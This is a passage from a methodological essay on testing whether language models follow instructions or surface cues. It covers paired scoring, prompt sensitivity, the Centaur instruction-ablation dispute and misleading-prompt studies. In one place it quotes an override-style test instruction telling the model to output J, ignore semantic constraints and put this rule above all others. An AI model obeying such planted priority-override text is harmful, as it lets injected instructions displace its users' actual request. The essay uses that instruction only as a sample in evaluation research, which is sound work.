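which runs from roughly 20% to 39%. This formula is a little too confident on small samples. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a correction that standard software includes. For 26 out of 88, the Wilson interval is 21% to 40%, so here the choice hardly matters. It matters a great deal when a model gets every item right, because the usual formula then gives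 an interval of zero width.

The interval is also valid only if the items are independent. If the 88 items were 22 questions in four wordings each, and the model responded the same way to all four wordings, the correct interval would be about twice as wide.

A tester who looked only at accuracy would report a fall from 96% to 58%, or 38 points. The 88 solvable items account for 30 of those points: 26 from answers that followed the label, and four from a net increase in other mistakes (from one on the aligned items to five on the conflict items). The remaining eight points come from questions that the model could not solve, where the label was right on the aligned items and wrong on the conflict items. Trusting the label may be a sensible guess for a model that cannot do the sum, so these eight points don't show that the model followed the label over the instruction.

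About four of the 88 successes may be lucky guesses, because a model that knew 84 answers and guessed the other 16 from four options would also score 88 on average. Asking each question several times removes most of these guesses.

The 30% also applies only to a cue of this strength. *The Model Says Walk* varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. It did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to drive. The preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way on both errands, although distance would make no difference at the car wash if the need for the car settled the question. That need only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh preferred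 driving at every distance, but its preference also varied with distance, so a test at 50 metres alone would have wrongly suggested that the need for the car settled its answer.

### Comparing each item with itself

The calculation depends on matching each conflict item with its own control. Let $b$ be the number of items that go from right to wrong between two versions, $c$ the number that go from wrong to right, and $N$ the total. Then

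$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \text{share of items that flip} = \frac{b+c}{N}.$$

If $b$ and $c$ are equal, accuracy stays level however large they are.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests models on pairs of equivalent questions. The original question describes a queue of 4 to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The equivalent version rewords some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles their order. Across 1,800 pairs, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original version and 72.0% on the equivalent one, but it answered both correctly in only about 55% of pairs. From the original to the equivalent version, 278 answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right.

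The standard test for such counts is McNemar's, which ignores the items that did not change and checks whether the flips favour one direction more than chance would explain. Here they do not, so neither wording is reliably easier for the model, but a third of its answers still changed. Some would have changed even with identical wording, because the researchers sampled the answers and sampling can give different answers to the same prompt.

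Pairing also makes real effects easier to detect. Some questions are hard in every version, and this shared difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B).$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how much pairing and repetition reduce noise in comparisons between two models, and the same algebra applies to two versions of an item. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach conventional significance. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models. Repetition helps so much because, on most of the tests Wang examined, a model's variation between attempts at the same question adds more noise than the choice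 of questions.

A paired score can also catch the model that always says "drive". For CORE-100, let $p_A$ be the share of answers that choose the constrained action when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ the share that choose it when the constraint is absent. The paired score is $S = p_A - p_R$. It is 1 for a model that always adapts to the constraint and 0 for one that always drives. Here are four of the ten models:

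| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on $p_A$ and fourth on $S$. All ten applied an absent constraint more often than they missed one that was present, so a test that used only the items with the constraint would have overrated them all.

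The grading must also suit each version. A GPT-5.4 judge given the same description of the constraint for both versions marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on items where the constraint no longer applied. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no such errors.

### Flips under irrelevant text

Adding a cue usually adds text, and any extra text can change a model's answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four standard tests. They asked each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, using ten different nonsense texts. Most models answered without reasoning first, and the rest used their lowest reasoning setting.

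For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the share of right answers. The average of $\Delta_i$ is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also report instability, the average of the absolute changes,

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|,$$

and the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. In percentage points, some of the results were:

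| Model and test | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Across the four tests, accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1 shows most clearly how gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. Its overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but on a tenth of the questions it lost about 20 points on average. The case with the highest instability, 13.6, illustrates this less well because overall accuracy also changed. The most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

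These figures exclude the effect of chance, which is large. When results are noisy, the worst tenth of questions will show an apparent loss even if nothing has changed. To estimate this effect, the researchers simulated "with nonsense" results by drawing from the answers given without it, then computed the same measures. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the raw loss on the worst tenth was 20.6 points, and chance alone would have produced 10.6. As a second check, they used half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, which was 12.0 points. Researchers can take the same precaution in a cue test by using one set of runs to choose the items the model can solve and another to measure cue following.

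A tester cannot screen out fragile questions by trying them on a different model, because the changes were uncorrelated between models on MMLU-Pro. The changes tended to be larger on questions the model was already unsure about without the nonsense, but their direction was not predictable. GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points when it wrote out its steps first. In Jiang and Zhai's queue task, GPT-5.4 gave equally correct answers to both versions of a question 79% of the time without reasoning and 99% at high reasoning effort, for queues of up to 1,024 people. A tester should therefore keep the reasoning setting the same across versions.

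### Formatting that leaves the meaning unchanged

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurement in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar of prompt formats that treats two formats as equivalent if they differ only in features such as separators, spacing, capital letters or the numbering of options. They then compared a model's best and worst accuracy over ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap was 7.5 points, and LLaMA-2-13B had a gap of 76 points on one task. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points. All these models are now obsolete, and the gap between best and worst is a poor measure of the effect of one arbitrary change because it tends to grow with the number of formats.

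*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a wider set of changes, though these models too now have successors. The table shows how many points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing, missing words | Padding with blank lines or symbols | Added material, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
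|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A model judge, with human annotators checking the riskiest changes, found that 99.8% of the altered prompts kept all the crucial information. Typos and missing words still make a text harder to read, so they are a harsher test than formatting changes alone. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that changes to the prompt account for about half of the variation in correctness for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each prompt ran only once, so some of the variation is chance.

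Some reported sensitivity is the fault of the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. On a science test called ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the listed options. The standard deviation was 28 points. When another model judged whether the written answer meant the same as the right one, the standard deviation was half a point. (Reading only the first output token, or overlooking a model's preference for one answer letter, can create false effects too.)

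Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. This holds for average accuracy, and fits the small effect of paraphrases on most models in *Brittlebench*, but it holds less well for single answers. When people graded the responses to 300 questions, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions and varied for the other 27%. On the difficult GPQA questions, the figure was 48%. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling cannot explain these changes.

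### The baseline for a claimed cue effect

Typos or layout changes alone can shift a model's score by several points, so a five-point fall between one aligned prompt and one conflict prompt is poor evidence that the model follows a cue. The relevant comparison is between the conflict prompt and a prompt with a change of the same size that points to no answer, such as the "new packaging" label in the rice example.

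Suppose the model chooses bag C on 26 of the 88 items when the bag is labeled "best value" and on 3 when it is labeled "new packaging". It chooses C with either label on 2 items, only with "best value" on 24, and only with "new packaging" on 1. The excess is 23 out of 88, or 26%, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 36%. If the two labels had equal influence, a split as uneven as 24 to 1 would occur less than once in 100,000 tests.

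The tester then repeats both versions with the instruction reworded. Excesses of 22%, 25% and 28% under three other wordings would suggest that the label has a general effect. Excesses of 2% or 3% would mean that the first wording caused most of the original excess.

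## Removing the instruction: the dispute over Centaur, a model of human choices

The tests so far keep the instruction and change the cue. In instruction ablation, a tester instead leaves the cue in place, removes all or part of the instruction, and measures how well the model still performs. A model that scores just as well without the instruction may never have used it. Partial-input baselines apply the same idea to datasets. The best-known dispute over such a test concerns Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments.

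### Centaur and Psych-101

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on a dataset called Psych-101. It contains 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments, written out as text. Each text covers one participant's whole session. It starts with the task instruction, then describes what the participant saw on each trial, which key they pressed and, in many experiments, what they earned. Double angle brackets mark each choice.

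The training loss counted only the human choices, so Centaur learned to predict them from all the text before them. It started from the base version of Llama, which had not been instruction-tuned, so no stage of its training rewarded obeying an instruction.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its average NLL was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning and 0.56 for a set of cognitive models. These are formulas from psychology, each designed for one kind of task, that describe for example how people learn from rewards. Taking the exponential turns an NLL into a typical probability per choice:

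$$e^{-0.44} \approx 0.64, \qquad e^{-0.58} \approx 0.56, \qquad e^{-0.56} \approx 0.57.$$

Centaur thus assigned a probability of about 64% (a geometric mean) to the choice a person actually made, against 56% for Llama. This difference compounds, so Centaur gives a sequence of 100 average choices a probability about $e^{14}$ times higher than Llama does, a factor of more than a million.

The researchers also tried Centaur on three experiments that were not in Psych-101. The first was a version of the two-step task about magic carpets, in which a first choice leads to a second one that may give a reward. Psych-101 contains a version about spaceships looking for treasure. The second was a three-armed bandit, a game of choosing repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs. Psych-101 has bandits with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The third was a test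 of logical reasoning with questions based on a law school entrance exam.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three-armed bandit | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

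These results are good evidence that Centaur did not just memorise stories or particular experiments, but much weaker evidence that it uses the instruction. A new cover story changes the words around a task but leaves the pattern of people's choices largely unchanged, and Centaur's input still included each participant's earlier choices.

### Separating the task from earlier choices

Earlier choices can be very informative by themselves. Suppose that people in a two-option task repeat their previous choice nine times out of ten. A rule that always gives repetition a probability of 0.9 would score

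$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33,$$

which is better than Centaur's average, without using a word of the task.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested for this kind of reliance by removing the task information in one condition and the earlier choices in another, where Centaur had to predict each trial in isolation. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on tasks where it saw only the choice history, but did worse than them on other tasks where the history was missing. Xie and Zhu conclude that Centaur may have learned a shortcut that does not depend on the task.

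Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, reconstruct what was left in these prompts. Xie and Zhu deleted the purpose of the game, the reward structure and every payoff from the prompt for a bandit task with 30 options whose payoffs are correlated. This left the list of possible actions, a marker for each new block and the choices. In multiple-cue judgement, people estimate a number from several clues. Xie and Zhu deleted the clues from that prompt, which left only a sequence of numbers.

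Oh and Gobet ran a similar history-only test on Centaur. On the 30-option bandit, its NLL rose from 1.82 with the full prompt to 2.62 with the history alone. These values correspond to probabilities of 16% and 7%, compared with 3% for guessing. As Xie and Zhu found, the history alone was enough to beat the cognitive model, which had an NLL of 2.76. But Centaur lost about half of its NLL advantage over guessing, whereas a model insensitive to the task would have lost none of it.

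The opposite test, which removes the history, is harder to interpret. Centaur was trained on whole sessions, so a prompt with a single trial is unfamiliar to it. Earlier choices are also legitimate evidence about a person, since some people take more risks than others. In *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026), a similar model predicted people's choices in one task better after seeing their choices in another, and the improvement depended on both sets of choices coming from the same person. Whether history counts as a superficial cue therefore depends on what the model is claimed to do. Using history is valid for predicting what someone will do next, but success that relies on it doesn't show that a model captures how people respond to the task.

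### The three conditions of Liu and Ding

Xie and Zhu left a minimal instruction in place, and Centaur might have inferred the rest of the instructions from it. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, published by Liu and Ding in December 2025, tested the model with the instruction either removed completely or replaced with a false one. The four tasks were the 30-option bandit, multiple-cue judgement, a gardening task and multi-task reinforcement learning, in which people learn from rewards across several related problems.

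In the gardening task, participants learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. They see a tree described by its leafiness and branchiness, and press I to plant it or J to reject it. The record of each trial lists the tree, the garden, the key pressed, the points earned and the points the other key would have earned.

Liu and Ding compared the original prompt with three altered ones:

| Condition | What the prompt contained | What they expected from a model that follows the task | Result |
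|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction free | The record of the trials | A score near chance and worse than the cognitive models | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks |
| Context free | Only the choices, such as a series of Is and Js | The same | Better than the cognitive models on two of the four |
| Misleading instruction | An order to output J, then the record of the trials | J every time, and so a poor match with people | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks |

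The misleading instruction was to always output J after the opening double bracket before each choice, ignore any semantic constraints, and put this rule above all others.

Centaur still scored significantly better on every task with the original prompt than with any altered one. Without the instruction, or with the misleading one, it beat ordinary Llama on only two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding acknowledge that Centaur remains sensitive to context, and suggest that the original prompts may have helped because they resembled the training data. But they conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

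The press release and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describe this experiment inaccurately. They say that the researchers added the instruction "Please choose option A" to multiple-choice questions, and that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. The instruction in the paper was the rule about J. The paper measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices that people had made. It did not score correct answers or count how often Centaur chose J.

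### Does the conclusion follow?

That measure is the main difficulty with the misleading condition. The participants never saw the rule about J. They were following the original instruction, and the score measures how well a model predicts their choices. If half of those choices were J, a model that obeyed the rule and always gave J a probability of 0.99 would score 2.31, far worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. Obeying the rule and predicting the choices therefore require different answers, and Centaur's training rewarded only prediction.

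The transcript also contradicts the rule, because each press of I is evidence that the participant is not obeying it. Suppose an obedient participant presses I by mistake 1% of the time and one who ignores the rule presses it half the time. Each press of I then shifts the odds by a factor of 50 towards "ignores the rule". A reader who began at 100 to 1 in favour of obedience would be at 25 to 1 against it after two presses. In multiple-cue judgement, the recorded answers are numbers, so every one breaks the rule. A model that understood the instruction perfectly, but took its task to be predicting this participant, would disregard the instruction.

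It is also doubtful that Centaur should fall to chance without the instruction. In the gardening task, one trial record shows that pressing J on a certain tree earned nothing and that planting it would have earned 50 points, and a person could work out the task from a few such lines. Liu and Ding raised this problem about Xie and Zhu's prompts and added the misleading instruction to deal with it, but that condition keeps the same trial records, and only the context-free condition removes them.

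Finally, Centaur could lose much of its accuracy on these tasks and still predict choices better than the cognitive models. Liu and Ding chose the four tasks on which Centaur had best captured human behaviour, and these also have the four largest gaps between Centaur and the cognitive models in the published scores, from 0.47 to 0.93. Some of the gap also arises because the cognitive models predict poorly. The one for the gardening task scored 0.91, which is worse than giving each option a probability of 50%. If half the choices were J, a model that gave J a probability of 80% on every trial would score about the same.

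The baselines were weak partly because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts cognitive models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit them to each person separately.

Oh and Gobet's results for Centaur on the same four tasks include the chance level, which makes them easier to judge. In the "content masked" condition, general phrases such as "some points" replace what participants saw and earned. In both this condition and the history-only one, the prompt begins with a minimal statement of which keys are available.

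| Task | Chance | Cognitive model | Full prompt | No instruction | Content masked | History only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-option bandit | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| Multiple-cue judgement | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Gardening | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task learning | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Removing the instruction cost Centaur at most 17% of its advantage over chance. Removing the content as well cost it between about 40% and all of that advantage. In the gardening task, Centaur fell exactly to chance and still "beat" the cognitive model. (The gardening figures need some caution. Oh and Gobet measured 0.49 with the full prompt where Centaur's authors had reported 0.38, possibly because of newer software, and Liu and Ding did find a significant loss without the instruction.)

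Part of Liu and Ding's case still holds. Centaur keeps most of its Psych-101 score when the instruction is removed, so a high score is not evidence that it uses the instruction. An emphatic order at the start of the prompt also did not dominate its predictions. These results matter because Binz and colleagues present Centaur as able to simulate "any experiment expressible in natural language". A researcher who wants to know how people would respond to a new rule needs a model that responds to the rule. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the critics had "done enough to shift the burden of proof", though they had tested only four tasks.

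A model that ignores the instruction may still be using the trees and the points, so the stronger conclusion, that Centaur succeeds through superficial cues, doesn't follow.

### Ablation across 27 experiments

To find out which parts of the prompt matter, Oh and Gobet divided it into four: the instruction, the stimuli (what the participant sees), the feedback and the choice history. They fine-tuned smaller models on Psych-101 and ran the ablations on eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in 27 experiments with a clear chance level. They report the share of the advantage over chance that survives:

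$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{ablated}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}.$$

$k$ is the number of options, and $\ln k$ is the NLL of random guessing. $R$ is 1 if the model's NLL doesn't change and 0 if it rises to $\ln k$.

| Prompt | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Instruction removed | 0.84 |
| Content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Choice history only | −0.26 |

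The order was the same for all eight models. Masking the content leaves each trial's layout intact, so the steep fall at that step is evidence against the idea that the models rely on the layout and the sequence of choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that choice history alone cannot explain the models' accuracy.

The negative values suggest that the altered prompts misled the models as well as withholding information. A model that had only lost information could guess and score 0, and to do worse than that it must be confidently wrong. On one version of the two-step task, Centaur's NLL rose from 0.48 to 1.18 when Oh and Gobet masked the content, while guessing would have given an NLL of 0.69. They note that a model may read "some points" as a real payoff. In two experiments, the models did better with the trial descriptions removed entirely than with their content masked. Ablation therefore measures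 both the value of the missing information and the harm done by an unfamiliar prompt.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With only the history, Centaur kept about 78% of its advantage over chance on a four-option bandit whose payoffs drift over time, and about 83% on a card game in which people decide whether to turn over another card. On a task where people choose between two products after seeing expert ratings, it kept none of its advantage, and its NLL rose from 0.06 to 0.74, slightly worse than a coin toss. Xie and Zhu's explanation therefore fits only some of the experiments in Psych-101.

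Even the modest drop in performance from removing the instruction may overstate how much the models use its rules. The instruction usually names the available keys, and so does the minimal statement in the content-masked prompts. On the Iowa gambling task, a game with four decks of cards, Centaur's score worsened from 0.91 with the full prompt to 1.08 without the instruction, but only to 0.97 with the content masked and the keys named. The missing list of keys may therefore have caused some of the drop without the instruction. A tester can check this by removing the goal and the payoff rules while keeping the list.

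Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. The fine-tuned models' predictions barely changed in the first, where people picked the odd one out of three objects and the trials were independent. In the second, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer, so the order mattered. Shuffling did change the predictions there. A model that had learned the structure of the two tasks would show this pattern, although two experiments are a small sample.

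Oh and Gobet's results show that the models use what participants saw and earned, which rebuts the claim that they rely on choice history alone. But the results don't show whether the models follow instructions, because Oh and Gobet removed the instruction and never replaced it with a different one. A model could use all that information and still not respond to a changed rule.

### When Centaur makes the choices itself

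Another way to remove the human history is to have the model make the choices itself. Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur the instruction and the first trial, then added each choice it made, and the result, to the prompt. They compared its performance in this setup with its accuracy at predicting the next human choice in an existing record.

One of their tasks was a two-armed bandit with a reversal. For 50 trials, the first option gave a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%, and then the probabilities swapped. A rule that usually repeats the last choice predicts a good player well, because it is wrong only around the reversal. When the same rule makes the choices itself, it doesn't respond to the change in rewards. Centaur predicted recorded choices better than Llama, but when it played, it adapted less clearly to the reversal. In some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end.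 The records came from a simulated learner, not people, so this is evidence about adapting to rewards more than about resembling humans.

The horizon task comes closer to a test of instruction following, because the prompt states a condition that should change behaviour. Each game begins with four forced choices, followed by either one or six free choices, and the prompt gives the length of the game. People explore more when they have six free choices, since they can use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's own choices did not show this effect, even though Centaur had been trained on the task and predicted human choices about as well as the cognitive model did.

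Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task and reported that it matched people well. It earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and sought out information to a similar degree. The two findings are compatible, since a model can match people's average score without changing its behaviour with the length of the game. The comparison between game lengths is more relevant to whether Centaur acts on a stated condition.

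The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101, requires players to discover an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

### Other critiques and the lack of a direct reply

Bowers and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur has not faced severe tests, that it lacks basic human limitations and that predicting behaviour successfully would not explain it. They report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple manipulations or absurd instructions. Critics' examples in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025) include recalling too many digits and reacting at superhuman speed. If the absurd instructions caused such behaviour, Centaur was responding to them, which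 is hard to reconcile with the claim that it ignores instructions. It may respond to some instructions and not to others, depending on how strongly the rest of the prompt suggests a different response.

Several other critiques concern explanation more than instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that a good fit to human choices is weak evidence of human-like processing. They report that other language models, given only information about the structure of the two-step task and no special training on it, fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did.

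The Centaur team does not seem to have published a direct reply to Liu and Ding. Live Science asked them for comment and had received none by publication. Many of them have since worked on a larger dataset, Psych-201, which covers about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced the dataset, and its co-authors include Jian-Qiao Zhu, one of the two critics who first raised the shortcut objection. The paper's main finding is that the training that turns language models into useful assistants makes them worse at modelling human behaviour. This supports the objection that a score for predicting people is a poor measure of whether a model follows instructions.

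### What a better test would score

A better test would change the instruction for people as well as for the model. In the gardening task, group A might receive the instruction to earn as many points as possible and group B the instruction to earn as few as possible, with the same trees and the same payoffs. The tester would then measure how much the correct instruction helps the model to predict each group. For group B, the gain is

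$$G_B = \text{NLL}(\text{B's choices} \mid \text{A's instruction}) - \text{NLL}(\text{B's choices} \mid \text{B's instruction}).$$

If the model gives B's choices a typical probability of 0.3 under the wrong instruction and 0.8 under the right one, the gain is $\ln(0.8/0.3)$, or 0.98. A model that ignores the instruction has a gain of zero, no matter how well it predicts people from the rest of the prompt. Averaging the gains for the two groups guards against mistaking greater confidence under one of the instructions for following it. Both prompts contain a complete instruction of a familiar kind, so the comparison avoids much of the disruption that ablation causes.

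The first few trials matter most because, after 20 trials, group B's choices show that its members are avoiding points, and a model can continue that pattern without the instruction. The tester should therefore report the gain separately for early and late trials. A gain near zero from the start would support Liu and Ding's conclusion.

The same design would fix the J test. If people were given the rule about J and obeyed it, predicting their choices and obeying the rule would require the same answer, and NLL would be a fair score. To test obedience alone, the tester could use a task where J is a permitted key, leave out the record of human choices, let the model choose from the first trial, and count how often it chooses J. A version of Llama trained to follow instructions could serve as a capability control. If it chose J every time and Centaur did not, the prompt would not explain Centaur's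 failure.

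## Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant, misleading or unusual one

Removing an instruction shows how well a model does without it, but not whether the model would do something else if told to. To test that, a tester has to replace the instruction with text that is irrelevant to the task, asks for a different task (a misleading instruction, like Liu and Ding's order to output J), or asks for something that goes against a habit.

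### Learning from bad prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tried this on natural language inference. They wrote more than 30 templates, which combined the premise and the hypothesis with different kinds of text:

| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that…?" |
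| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as…?" |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes |
| Null | None |

In the main comparison, the answer was always "yes" or "no". The researchers trained most of the models on a few labelled examples in one template and compared how fast their accuracy rose. They gave GPT-3, the largest model, 16 examples in its prompt instead.

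Every model learned about as fast with irrelevant text as with a proper instruction. Results with misleading templates varied by model. ALBERT, the smallest model, did significantly worse with moderately misleading templates than with proper instructions, but not with extremely misleading ones. The smaller version of T0, a model trained on hundreds of instructions, did significantly worse with the extremely misleading templates but not with the moderately misleading ones. GPT-3 did significantly worse only when it was given no added text.

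Learning speed is a weak test of instruction following, because the labelled examples also reveal the task. Anyone who sees 16 sentence pairs with the right answers can work out what the answers depend on, whatever question comes with them.

The results without examples are harder to dismiss. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78% when asked whether we are justified in saying the hypothesis, and also 78% when asked whether the hypothesis was grammatically correct. Every sentence in the test set was grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" each time and scored 52.7%. On average, though, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind of template.

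The answer words mattered more than the template. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy with one good instruction was 22 points lower when "no" meant entailment and "yes" meant no entailment. T0 learned faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". Replacing the instruction but keeping the answer words may therefore leave a strong cue in place.

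Webson and Pavlick concluded that the models did not ignore their prompts entirely, because the kind of template made some difference.

### The same prompts put to people

The argument relied on the assumption that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with 504 online workers. Each person first answered one test item, with no examples or feedback, and then four control items.

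For the misleading instructions, the researchers hand-picked items where following the instruction and doing the usual inference task give different answers. In one, a passage explains that male rabbits are called bucks and females are called does. The prompt asks whether the passage shares many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The correct answer is yes, but someone who does the inference task out of habit will answer no.

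The next table shows how often people and models gave the right answer *to the inference task* under two of the prompts. For the misleading prompt, a low score means that they followed the instruction.

| Added text | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant remark about Middle English | 79% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| "Does that have the same meaning as…?" | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

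People also did the inference task when the instruction was irrelevant. Given two sentences, an unrelated remark and a choice between "yes" and "no", they guessed that they should say whether one sentence followed from the other. A model that does the same is making a reasonable guess, so Webson and Pavlick's results with irrelevant text are a much weaker criticism of models.

When the instructions were misleading, people generally did the task that the prompt named, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people across the misleading prompts as a whole, despite its result in the table, but it varied a lot from prompt to prompt. All four models are now obsolete.

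People who got both inference control items right showed much the same pattern as the whole group, so finding inference too hard does not explain why they avoided it.

### When a reader repairs the instruction

People don't always follow instructions literally either. In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues gave students 32 items in a row with the same instruction. After each answer, some students received feedback that was always based on the inference task, whatever the instruction said.

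One student was told to judge paraphrases and began by doing that. The feedback didn't match the student's answers, and the student soon worked out that the second sentence only had to be true given the first. By the end, the student was doing inference under a paraphrasing instruction, much as the models in the 2021 study had learned to do from labelled examples.

Another student had to say whether sentences were grammatical and received no feedback. Nearly every answer was "yes", which struck the student as odd for a test, so they decided that "grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement". But one person who was given the grammar instruction and feedback that contradicted it never settled on a single task.

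Charitable reinterpretation is therefore a rival explanation whenever a model departs from a strange instruction. The model may have ignored the instruction, or its answer may fit what a sensible reader would think the writer meant. Three checks help to tell these apart:

- Put the same prompt to people who see it for the first time. If they follow it literally, repair is a poor excuse for the model. This counts against T0++, which gave inference answers from the first item, where people mostly did as the prompt asked.
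- Say that the instruction is intentional, for example with "Answer this exact question, even if it seems odd." A reader who had repaired the instruction should now follow it. Since any such sentence also draws attention to the instruction, the tester needs a comparison prompt with a neutral sentence such as "Please read the question carefully."
- Make the replacement a task that someone might plausibly want done. The less odd the request, the less reason there is to repair it.

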